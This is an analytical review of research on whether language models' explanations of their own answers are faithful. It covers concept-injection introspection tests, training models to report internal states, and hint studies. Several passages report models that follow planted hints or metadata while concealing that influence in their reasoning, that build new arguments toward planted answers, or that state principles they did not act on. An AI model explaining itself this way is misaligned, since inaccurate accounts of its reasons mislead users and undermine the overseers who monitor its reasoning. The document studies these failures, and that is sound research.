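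The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to make choices that common sense could not predict. The model chose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, so Gregor might prefer a noisy machine. In training, the model saw only pairs of options and the right choice. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

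Early in training, the model's choices correlated strongly with the characters' preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Even these reports don't prove the report link, because the model could have stored each preference twice, once for choosing and once for describing. Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared 32 models that chose well and reported accurately with 32 that chose well but reported badly. Each had learned one new character through a small set of added weights. The researchers estimated how much each part of that set contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contributions to the two tasks were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08 (identical patterns would score 1).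 Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

The scores overlapped too much to judge a single model by them. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly by some other means.

This is good evidence that choices and reports can share a cause. But the choices and reports came from separate conversations, so the cause they share is a standing preference in the weights. Ruth wants to know why the model refused her on one occasion. It might correctly say that it weighs income heavily and still have refused her because of her debts.

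### What counts as introspection

Researchers usually discuss the report link as introspection, which they define in different ways. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey gives his own criteria and quotes several other definitions, including the first three below.

- Binder and colleagues (2024) define introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from one's training data alone.
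- Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require an accurate report of an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process that links the state to the report.
- Song and colleagues (2025) require privileged access. The process has to reveal internal states more reliably than any equally cheap method open to an outsider with no special knowledge.
- Lindsey requires accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. A grounded report would change if the state did. Internality means that the state's influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. Metacognitive representation means that the model registers the state as its own state, and doesn't just voice it.

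A model that has refused nine loan applicants in one conversation might reread its refusals and conclude that it is a cautious lender. Comșa and Shanahan's definition seems to count this as introspection, because caution caused the refusals and the refusals led to the report. Binder and colleagues' definition seems to count it too, because the training data didn't include this conversation. Song and colleagues would exclude it because anyone could draw the same conclusion from the refusals, and Lindsey would exclude it because the model's caution influences the report through the text.

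Lindsey's criteria are stricter than a self-explanation needs. If a model writes out its reasoning and that reasoning affects its answer, the model can report its reason by reading what it wrote. It also doesn't have to represent its belief as a belief. The man with the umbrella says "because rain was forecast", which is a remark about the weather, but he still reports his reason if he mentions the forecast rather than his promise because the forecast moved him. Comșa and Shanahan's definition comes closest to this requirement. Privileged access is more useful as a test than as a definition, because an outsider's success shows how accurate guessing can be.

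None of these definitions requires the answer link, so a model could have perfect insight into its belief about Ruth's postcode and still be wrong to give that belief as the reason for its answer.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment uses a method he calls concept injection, in which the researcher plants a state whose content is already known.

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
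2. Subtract its average activations for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher can plant thoughts in its activations and will do so on half the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects a planted thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. On the trials with an injection, add the vector to one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

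A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something before it named the concept. Otherwise, the model could have inferred from its own words that a concept had been planted. With 50 random words as the concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey planted nothing, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials.

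Success depended heavily on the layer and peaked about two thirds of the way through the network. After injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising that it had been injected. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100. The question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials looked like introspection.

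After an injection that represented text in capital letters, the model correctly linked the thought to shouting but also embellished, calling it "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the experiment supports only the detection and basic identification of the injected concept.

In a related test, he planted a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could both repeat the sentence and name the planted word more often than chance, so they weren't mistaking the planted word for part of the text.

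Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-explanation. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an answer himself, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident. If he had inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before the filled-in answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation of why it had come to mind. Inserting the concept after the answer had no similar effect. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier state, as the report link requires. But the answer link was missing, because Lindsey had supplied the word.

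### Other ways to get a yes

A model could say "yes" to a question about planted thoughts without having detected one. *Introspection or entropy?* describes tests of this on 14 open-weight models. The researcher planted concepts in the models and asked either about planted thoughts or about something unrelated, such as "Is the Earth flat?" Planting a concept raised the score for "yes" on the unrelated questions too. On average, the score rose only 0.013 more for the question about planted thoughts, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 more to 2.83 less.

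The proposed explanation is that injection makes a model less sure of the answer it was going to give, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes" whatever the question.

Lindsey checked Claude with unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But he counted answers, and as with patching, the scores can change without changing the count. An injection that adds 3 to the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" would leave "no" the likelier answer if that difference started at −10, but would make "yes" likelier if it started at −1. Claude denied having a planted thought in all 100 control trials, so the difference probably didn't start near zero for that question, but only the scores themselves could rule out a general shift toward "yes" as the explanation.

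A model may also name the right concept without recognising it. The vector is still active while the model writes its reply, so once the model has written "the thought is about", the vector makes "oceans" a likely next word. To check whether the models recognised what was planted, the researcher sometimes planted "masquerades" and asked about oceans. None of the 14 models answered "yes" significantly more often when the planted concept matched the question. This is strong evidence that their "yes" answers had little to do with which concept was planted. Claude Opus 4.1 was not among the models tested, so the result doesn't settle whether the same is true of it.

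One way to keep the vector from pushing the model directly towards a word is to remove it before the model answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this by injecting the concept only into the results that attention layers had stored for an earlier stretch of text. When the prompt explained how a model might read such stored results, the model reported the injection 39.9 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent of trials. Without the explanation, the injection had a negligible effect. Even with the vector removed, a stored trace of "bread" could still make the word more likely, much as an earlier mention of bread would.

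Even if Zakharova is wrong to deny that a conversation contains a subject that could introspect, it is hard to see why training would have taught that subject to do so. Models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. That text includes many descriptions of inner life, so models learn how such descriptions sound, but examining their own activations wouldn't help them much to predict what a stranger will say about her inner life.

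This is a good reason to expect little introspection and to look first for simpler explanations, but it doesn't rule introspection out. Lindsey suggests that the mechanisms behind it could have developed for other purposes, such as detecting when a word doesn't fit its context. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, training on choices alone eventually produced accurate reports. But abilities that arise this way may well be narrow, and Lindsey thinks the most likely explanation of his results is several separate mechanisms.

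### Asking where the change was

Instead of asking a yes-or-no question, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, showed a model ten sentences, planted a concept in its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. A general bias towards answering "yes" would not help the model here. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It did best when the concept was injected in the first few layers, whereas Lindsey's detection rate peaked in much later layers, so the two tasks probably rely on different mechanisms.

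In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" as a possible answer and looked for the parts of the network that produce the report. Three open models each had to choose from ten positions in a fixed text. They found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, and correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

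Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two sets of attention heads. "Gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. When they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried a position. These interventions are better evidence than accuracy alone that the report depends on the planted change, because they show how the change reaches the report.

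But a model may not need much insight to find the change. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a version with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published weights from many stages of training. They also trained a simple probe to read the position from the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Probe is right | Model is right |
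|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before training, when the weights were still random, the probe was right in 37.2 per cent of trials, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. So an injection leaves an obvious trace, and a model can report the injection's position without wide access to its own workings. The success is also fragile, since the trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when the researchers planted the concept at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

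A model's answer can also leave out information about its internal state. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether anything had changed inside it. The model gave the same answer on every scorable trial, but its stated confidence tended to be lower when there had been an intervention. In a random pair of trials, one with an intervention and one without, the trial with the intervention would have the lower confidence about 65 per cent of the time.

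The greatest weakness of the location test for studying self-explanation is that identifying a position doesn't give a reason. According to Rubin and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. Similarly, a loan officer who tells Ruth only that something about her application bothered him hasn't explained why he refused it.

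### A tool that promises relief

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested reports that models give while they work. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time with a new demand. With every action, a model also had to describe its state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

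Some runs included a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool had no effect on the task, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. After a model used the tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A plainly described tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect on every model and no effect on Opus. When the first tool kept its soothing description but returned a neutral message, ratings fell by 1.29 points. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when the model was told to ignore such language and report only on the task.

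These ratings clearly don't track progress on the task. It's less clear whether they also lack a report link, because the functional state that Szeider held fixed was the state of the task. He didn't measure the models' activations, and he accepts that the tool's description may have changed an internal state that the ratings then reflected correctly. Similarly, a patient who says her headache is better after taking a sugar pill may be right. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to find the internal state and hold it fixed while changing the description.

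*Don't Ask* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a report depends on the state it names. Steering models' activations in directions associated with emotions changed the models' numerical ratings of their own states as expected. But a rating often matched the measured state for another emotion better than the measured state for the emotion in the question. The ratings therefore depended on internal states but were not specific to the state they named, which makes them poor evidence of that state.

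### Teaching a model to describe its own workings

If training hasn't encouraged accurate reports, researchers can train for them directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used established interpretability methods to find the right answers to three kinds of question, then trained models to give those answers.

One question was what kind of text activates a given feature. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names". Another was how the output would change if researchers patched in an activation from a different text. For "Paris is the capital of", a patch from a sentence about Rome might change "France" to "Italy". The third was whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if researchers removed a hint such as "Hint: B".

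| Task | Model explaining itself | Different model explaining it | Without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of a patch (% exactly right) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint (% exactly right) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The features came from Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-8B was the outside model. The two models swapped roles in the other tasks. Models clearly learned to answer these questions, and each did better on itself than a different model did. Greater size didn't make up for being a different model. Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, scored at most 74.1 on the smaller model's features.

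But closely related models did as well as the model itself. Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on those features, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. This supports Song and colleagues' argument, as Lindsey reports it, that a model is good at predicting itself because no other model is as similar to it. Similar models represent things in similar ways, so each can interpret the other's features.

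The model didn't have to find the feature, either, because Li and colleagues inserted the vector into its input, like an extra word, and asked about it. That is like showing Ruth's loan officer a note in his own shorthand and asking him to read it. He may read it better than a stranger could, but that doesn't show he knows which of his notes led him to refuse her. Predicting a patch is closer to giving a reason, since it requires saying what would change the answer. But a model could often guess "Italy" from general knowledge, and the outsider scored 54.1 per cent without being the model in question.

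A model trained to report its income state from ordinary loan applications can also get every report right by reading the income in the text. The 2026 study *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* calls this causal bypass, because the report depends on something correlated with the state rather than on the state itself. The study trained hundreds of models to report simple signals, such as the activation of a single neuron, and found that ordinary training led to bypass. Models trained to report signals that researchers had changed directly were more accurate on both natural and planted values, especially on unfamiliar data. The same training might work for Ruth's refusal if researchers could find the model's income state and change it without changing her application.

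### Attitudes or mechanisms

The experiments differ in what the models reported, and few of the states were both attitudes and causes of an answer.

| Work | What the model reported | Kind of state | Did it move an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and colleagues | How heavily it weighs an attribute | Probably an attitude, a standing preference | Yes, across many choices |
| Lindsey, planted thought | A concept | Unclear, since a concept alone is not a belief or goal | Not tested |
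| Lindsey, supplied word | Whether it meant to say the word | Perhaps an attitude, an intention | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Where a change occurred | Mechanism | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | What a patch would do | Mechanism | In some cases |
| *Interventional Training* | A neuron's activation | Mechanism | Not tested |

After training, some models can report mechanisms as well as attitudes. A defender of the restricted reading should therefore appeal to what the listener asked, rather than claim that models can't report mechanisms. A woman who practises with a heart monitor may learn to tell her pulse without it, but her pulse isn't the reason she voted as she did. Likewise, a model that can report a neuron's activation makes no mistake by leaving it out when Ruth asks for its reasons.

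Models can be trained to report their internal states, which is also a reason not to define attitudes by reportability. By Stich's test of access, a neuron's activation would come closer to being a belief once a model learned to report it, even if the model could do nothing else with that information. Evans's test avoids this result because it requires a belief to serve many projects, and this activation would serve only to produce a report. The words that a model is ready to say are better candidates for attitudes, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the model also uses them in its reasoning.

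That defence doesn't apply when the question is about method, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did its sum, because an accurate answer would have to describe the mechanism. Li and colleagues trained models on single features, patches and hints, which is still some way from training them to describe two pathways that run in parallel and then combine.

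## Influences the model leaves out of its explanation

The restricted reading lets a model leave out anything that influenced its answer without being one of its reasons. Suppose a bank's model refuses Ruth a loan partly because it is biased against surnames like hers, but gives only her low income as the explanation. A defender of the restricted reading could say that her surname was a cause of the refusal but not a reason for it, so the explanation contains no mistake. The main objection to the restricted reading is that it seems to excuse a model that hides or fails to detect a bias, when biases are what many people most want explanations to reveal.

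The problem is older than language models, because people's explanations leave out influences too.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a mock consumer survey in which passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. They cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

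Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements. When asked why they made a choice, they work out what would plausibly lead a person to make it, much as a stranger would.

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that this view is very hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any accurate report as a theory that happened to be right. They also objected that many of the experiments asked people about effects that show up only when one compares groups. For example, a shopper who saw one row of stockings could not know what she would have chosen from a different row. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people report well on what they attended to during a task, but tend to guess when asked about causes they never attended to.

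Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned whether position influenced the shoppers' choices at all. Shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right. A shopper who switches to each new pair that seems at least as good as the best so far will end up with the last one, even though she chose by comparing quality.

If that is right, the shopper who says "this pair is better made" has given her motivating reason, even though her belief is false. The order of the stockings helped produce that belief, but she did not weigh it when choosing. So her explanation is accurate on the restricted reading but incomplete on the unrestricted one.

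Her denial, "Position made no difference", is a claim about causes, and it is false on both readings if she would have picked another pair from a rearranged row. One could defend her by saying she thought the question was whether she chose the pair *for* its place in the row. But the restricted reading excuses only silence about a cause, so it does not excuse a model that tells Ruth her surname had no effect when it did.

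### Hints that models follow without saying so

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the researchers put worked examples before each question and reordered the examples' options so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

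Those models are long out of date and had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

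Young then tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on the method used to classify a text as acknowledging a hint. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to one set of 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

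Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests of this kind are becoming less useful because newer models rarely fall for planted cues, which leaves less to detect. In a summary of that work, Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic stopped using the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A replication from October 2026 suggests that the retirement was premature, at least for other developers' models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer, surrounded by metadata with a wrong answer inside an answer tag. Every model chose that answer more often than it did without the tag. GPT-5.5 chose the planted answer without acknowledging the hint in its reasoning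 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. For gpt-oss-120b and an Nvidia model, the difference was 3 points. How often a model followed the tag was a poor guide to how often it concealed the tag's influence. Gemini 3 Flash followed the tag most often but was in the middle of the range for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but followed the tag only moderately often.

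In all of these experiments, the researchers assume the lenient unrestricted reading, which allows summaries. They count the text as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text doesn't mention it, whatever kind of influence the hint was.

### Was the hint a consideration?

On the restricted reading, leaving out a hint is an error only if the model represented the hint as a consideration in favour of its answer. Suppose a prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A model might take this as testimony and reason that professors are usually right. If its explanation then mentions only chemistry, it has left out one of its reasons. But the same sentence might just make "B" a more likely output, as a copying head makes "Dalloway" more likely after "Mrs". The answer would change in both cases, so the change doesn't show which one happened.

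In a keyword count across his 12 models, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking that came before the answer and in about 28.6 per cent of the answers themselves. If the thinking says "the professor thinks B, so I'll go with B" and the answer gives only chemical reasons, the answer omits a consideration that the model wrote down and acted on, which is an error on either reading. The count alone can't show how many cases were this clear. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, points out that a model may mention a cue in a final check that didn't influence its reasoning.

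Dhoot and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 3, through successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata pointed to a different one, and wrote that it would go with the metadata without knowing why, so it openly reported the metadata as a consideration. After the next stage, which used comparisons between better and worse answers, it followed the metadata less often, but when it did, it tended to build a new derivation that ended at the planted answer. In one trace, the model took the success rate listed in the metadata, 0.73, as a sign that the answer might be D, and then found an argument for D. Because the model used the metadata as evidence, an explanation that gave only the argument would omit a reason.

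The labels in such studies can hide whether a trace mentioned the hint at all. In OLMo 3's final version, 76 per cent of the traces that counted as concealing the hint still mentioned the metadata somewhere, but did not attribute the answer to it. A mention is weaker evidence that the model treated the metadata as a consideration than an attribution would be, but stronger evidence than no mention.

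| Influence | What the evidence favours | Is leaving it out an error on the restricted reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the stockings | A cause that worked by way of a belief about quality | Probably not |
| Every example answered "(A)" | Nothing decisive; copying could explain it | Unknown |
| A hint credited in the thinking but not in the answer | A consideration | Yes |
| A tag that OLMo 3 treated as evidence before arguing for its answer | A consideration | Yes, if the explanation gives only the argument |
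| A tag that the model followed and never mentioned | Nothing decisive | Unknown |

Researchers could settle more of these cases by varying how strong the hint is as evidence, for example by replacing the professor with a coin toss. A model that follows the professor but ignores the coin is treating the hint as testimony, while one that follows both equally is probably responding only to the presence of a letter. This is the same check as varying the size of Ruth's loan to see whether the effect of an income state depends on its content.

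### Correlating influence with mention

A model could pass a simple hint test by mentioning everything. An explanation that repeats the whole question, for example, includes every word that mattered but doesn't show which ones they were. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore proposed that explanations should mention influential factors more often than factors with no influence.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give a simple version of this measure. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its new explanation contains the word. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the answer changing and the explanation mentioning the inserted word. Here is an invented case with 1,000 insertions.

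| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The word didn't change the answer | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Call the four inner cells a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower one. The correlation is then

(ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

which gives (60 × 810 − 40 × 90) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 150 × 850) ≈ 0.42. A score of 1 would mean that the model mentioned exactly the words that changed its answers, and 0 would mean that mention and influence were unrelated.

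The model in this example mentions 60 per cent of the words that matter and 10 per cent of the others. At those rates, it would score 0.52 if half of all insertions changed its answer, but 0.19 if only 1.4 per cent did, which was the rate for Qwen 2.5 72B on one set of questions. So the score depends partly on how often the researchers' insertions change the answer. To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues also asked models for explanations of different lengths and measured how well mentions separated influential words from the rest across all those lengths. They studied 75 models, and within each family the larger ones scored higher on every measure.

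The test assumes the lenient unrestricted reading, because it measures whether a word changed the answer, not whether the model took the word to favour that answer. This distinction matters in one of Siegel and colleagues' examples. A text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and Qwen had to say whether it followed that the older man was outdoors. At first, Qwen gave a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", Qwen gave 93.8 per cent to the answer that he was outdoors, and explained that he was sweeping the ground. The researchers call this explanation unfaithful because it doesn't mention "greyish".

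The verdict is harder to reach on the restricted reading. The extra word may have disturbed the processing in some way unrelated to greyness. It could also have worked as a small piece of evidence, since a person who can see that a building is grey may well be standing outside it. The sweeping could have been a real reason too, although it hadn't been enough before. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

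The measure also misses some reasons. A word can give the model a second sufficient reason for an answer it would have given anyway. Because the word doesn't change the answer, the model scores lower if it truthfully mentions the word.

### Predicting a model from what it says

Mayne and colleagues start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that a patient has no heart disease because he is young, an observer would expect a different answer about an older patient with the same symptoms.

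They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, covering matters such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For each pair, five other models saw the first case and the tested model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to the second case. They did this once with the tested model's explanation and once without. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

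If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. In the experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the tested model, for gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent.

Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, and in their summary they use the term "egregious unfaithfulness". Among the ten models with listed figures, the rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. A model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly, so not every wrong prediction is due to the explanation. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain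 of only 77.8 per cent, compared with the measured gain of 35.6 per cent.

These results support self-explanation less than they seem to. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. With GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. An outsider's account of why someone might give that answer therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the predictive value. Nisbett and Wilson thought people give this sort of account of themselves. The remaining tenth is still evidence that models know something about their own decisions, though they may have learned it as a general fact in training.

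The measure is closer to the unrestricted reading, because information about any cause helps a predictor, whether or not the cause was a reason. But it doesn't fit either reading exactly, since it doesn't require an explanation to describe the whole process and it gives full credit to an accurate guess.

Researchers can find a bias without planting a hint. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and said that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

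We can't tell from two answers whether GPT-5.2 represented the pedestrians' sex as a consideration, but even on the restricted reading we can fault its explanation without knowing. A model that acted on the principle in the first case should have gone straight on in the second as well. Unless its answers varied by chance or some other consideration overrode the principle, it gave a reason it hadn't acted on. The restricted reading therefore excuses less than the objection claims, because an explanation that leaves out a bias usually gives another reason instead, and that reason may be false.

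Most of the highly misleading explanations did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. In predictions of people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to sex, race or age made little difference. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task. However, they had no obvious incentive to mislead in these settings.

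### Naming the attribute that mattered

A bias is hard to classify because it may not be a consideration at all. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026), Freedman and Toni avoid this difficulty by studying only influences that anyone would recognise as considerations. They had models choose between two options described by four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. The model had to pick a drug and name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

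The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from a model's earlier choices. An attribute's contribution to a new choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy 0.9. If drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, efficacy contributes 1.8 in A's favour and safety 1.5 against it. If the other attributes are equal, the method predicts that the model will choose A and that efficacy drives the choice.

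Across eight model settings and three subjects, the method predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. The attribute the model named matched the one the method inferred was driving its choices 61.0 per cent of the time. This rate ranged from 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano choosing between software to 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini, with thinking switched on, choosing between policies. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

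This comparison assumes something like the restricted reading. It treats the weights as the model's priorities and tests whether the model names the right one, without penalising it for omitting anything else. On this test, models often gave a reason that was real but not the main one. Some mismatches may be innocent. In the example above, a model that answers "safety" may be reporting what it generally cares about most instead of what decided this case, and the question doesn't clearly separate the two. The inferred driver is also an estimate from many choices, so it may be wrong about a particular choice.

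### Rewarding models for mentioning influences

Developers can try to train models not to leave out influences. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026) with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either a single word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer, or for leaving out one that had not. These two cases are the upper left and lower right cells of the two-by-two table.

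For inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. The scores for user hints warrant more caution, because the paper reports the same pair, 0.664 and 0.607, for this training and a different method. The researchers also used the untrained models' answers to decide which insertions were influential, and training may have changed those answers.

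A different method trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well, but in their explanations they still often wrote that the word had no effect. So a model that can detect an influence may still leave it out of its explanation, or even deny it. This weakens the argument that a model didn't mention an influence because it couldn't detect it.

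The reward follows the lenient, unrestricted reading and creates a problem that only the restricted reading reveals. In the paper's example, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, it answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The model could earn the reward by writing either "the word 'secretly' changed my answer" or "Jordan hid what he was doing, which suggests that he wanted credit". The second explanation presents the word as a consideration, so it would be false if the word had influenced the answer in some other way. But the reward depends only on whether the word appears. This training could therefore teach a model to invent a rationale for every influence it detects.

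### Accuracy about reasons and completeness about causes

The best reply to the objection is that accuracy about reasons and completeness about causes are separate standards, and a user may need both. "I refused because your income is low" can accurately state the model's reason and still leave out that Ruth's surname changed the outcome. She needs to know the reason if she wants to argue with the bank, but to judge whether it treated her fairly, she needs to know about the surname's effect, whether or not the surname counts as a reason.

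Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that explanations should also help people act, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Ruth, for example, might spend a year raising her income and then find that the bank refuses her again.

How much the reply concedes depends on how the surname worked.

- Her surname may have done everything and her income nothing. The explanation is then false on both readings.
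- The model may distrust people with surnames like hers. Suppose the state responsible for the refusal also leads it to recommend extra identity checks and to doubt her payslips. By Evans's test it is then an attitude, and leaving out what the model holds against her is an error even if the model can't report it.
- Her surname may have made the model read her payslips less favourably, so that it came to believe she wouldn't repay. "Because you are unlikely to repay" is then a true statement of its reason.

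The objection succeeds in the last case, which is similar to the stockings. Under the restricted reading, the model's explanation is accurate, but that is little comfort to Ruth. To find the surname's influence, an auditor has to change the surname on many applications and count the refusals. This doesn't require an explanation from the model, so the restricted reading doesn't help find the influence.

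The restricted reading also doesn't help us decide which causes a complete explanation should include. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer. A comma and a surname may both affect an answer without the model representing either as a consideration, and the restricted reading treats them alike. Ruth would want to know about the surname but not the comma, because lenders shouldn't judge people by their surnames. We can't derive that judgement about fairness from any theory of attitudes.

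The distinction between reasons and causes still has some practical use once an audit has found a bias, because the remedy depends on it. If the model treated the surname as a consideration but didn't report it, training the model to disclose its reasons may help. If the surname affected the output without being a consideration, even a model that reported all its reasons would leave it out. The developers would then have to remove the influence or train the model to report such causes without presenting them as reasons.

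But the restricted reading is easy to abuse, because a model's owner has an interest in calling its biases mere causes, and the available evidence often can't show otherwise. A fair rule would put the burden of proof on whoever makes that claim. The bank would have to show that the model did not treat the surname as a reason against Ruth, both by varying what the surname could be evidence for and by looking for the same internal state in other tasks. No developer could yet meet that burden for the hints that GPT-5.5 followed without mentioning, since nobody has run such tests on them.
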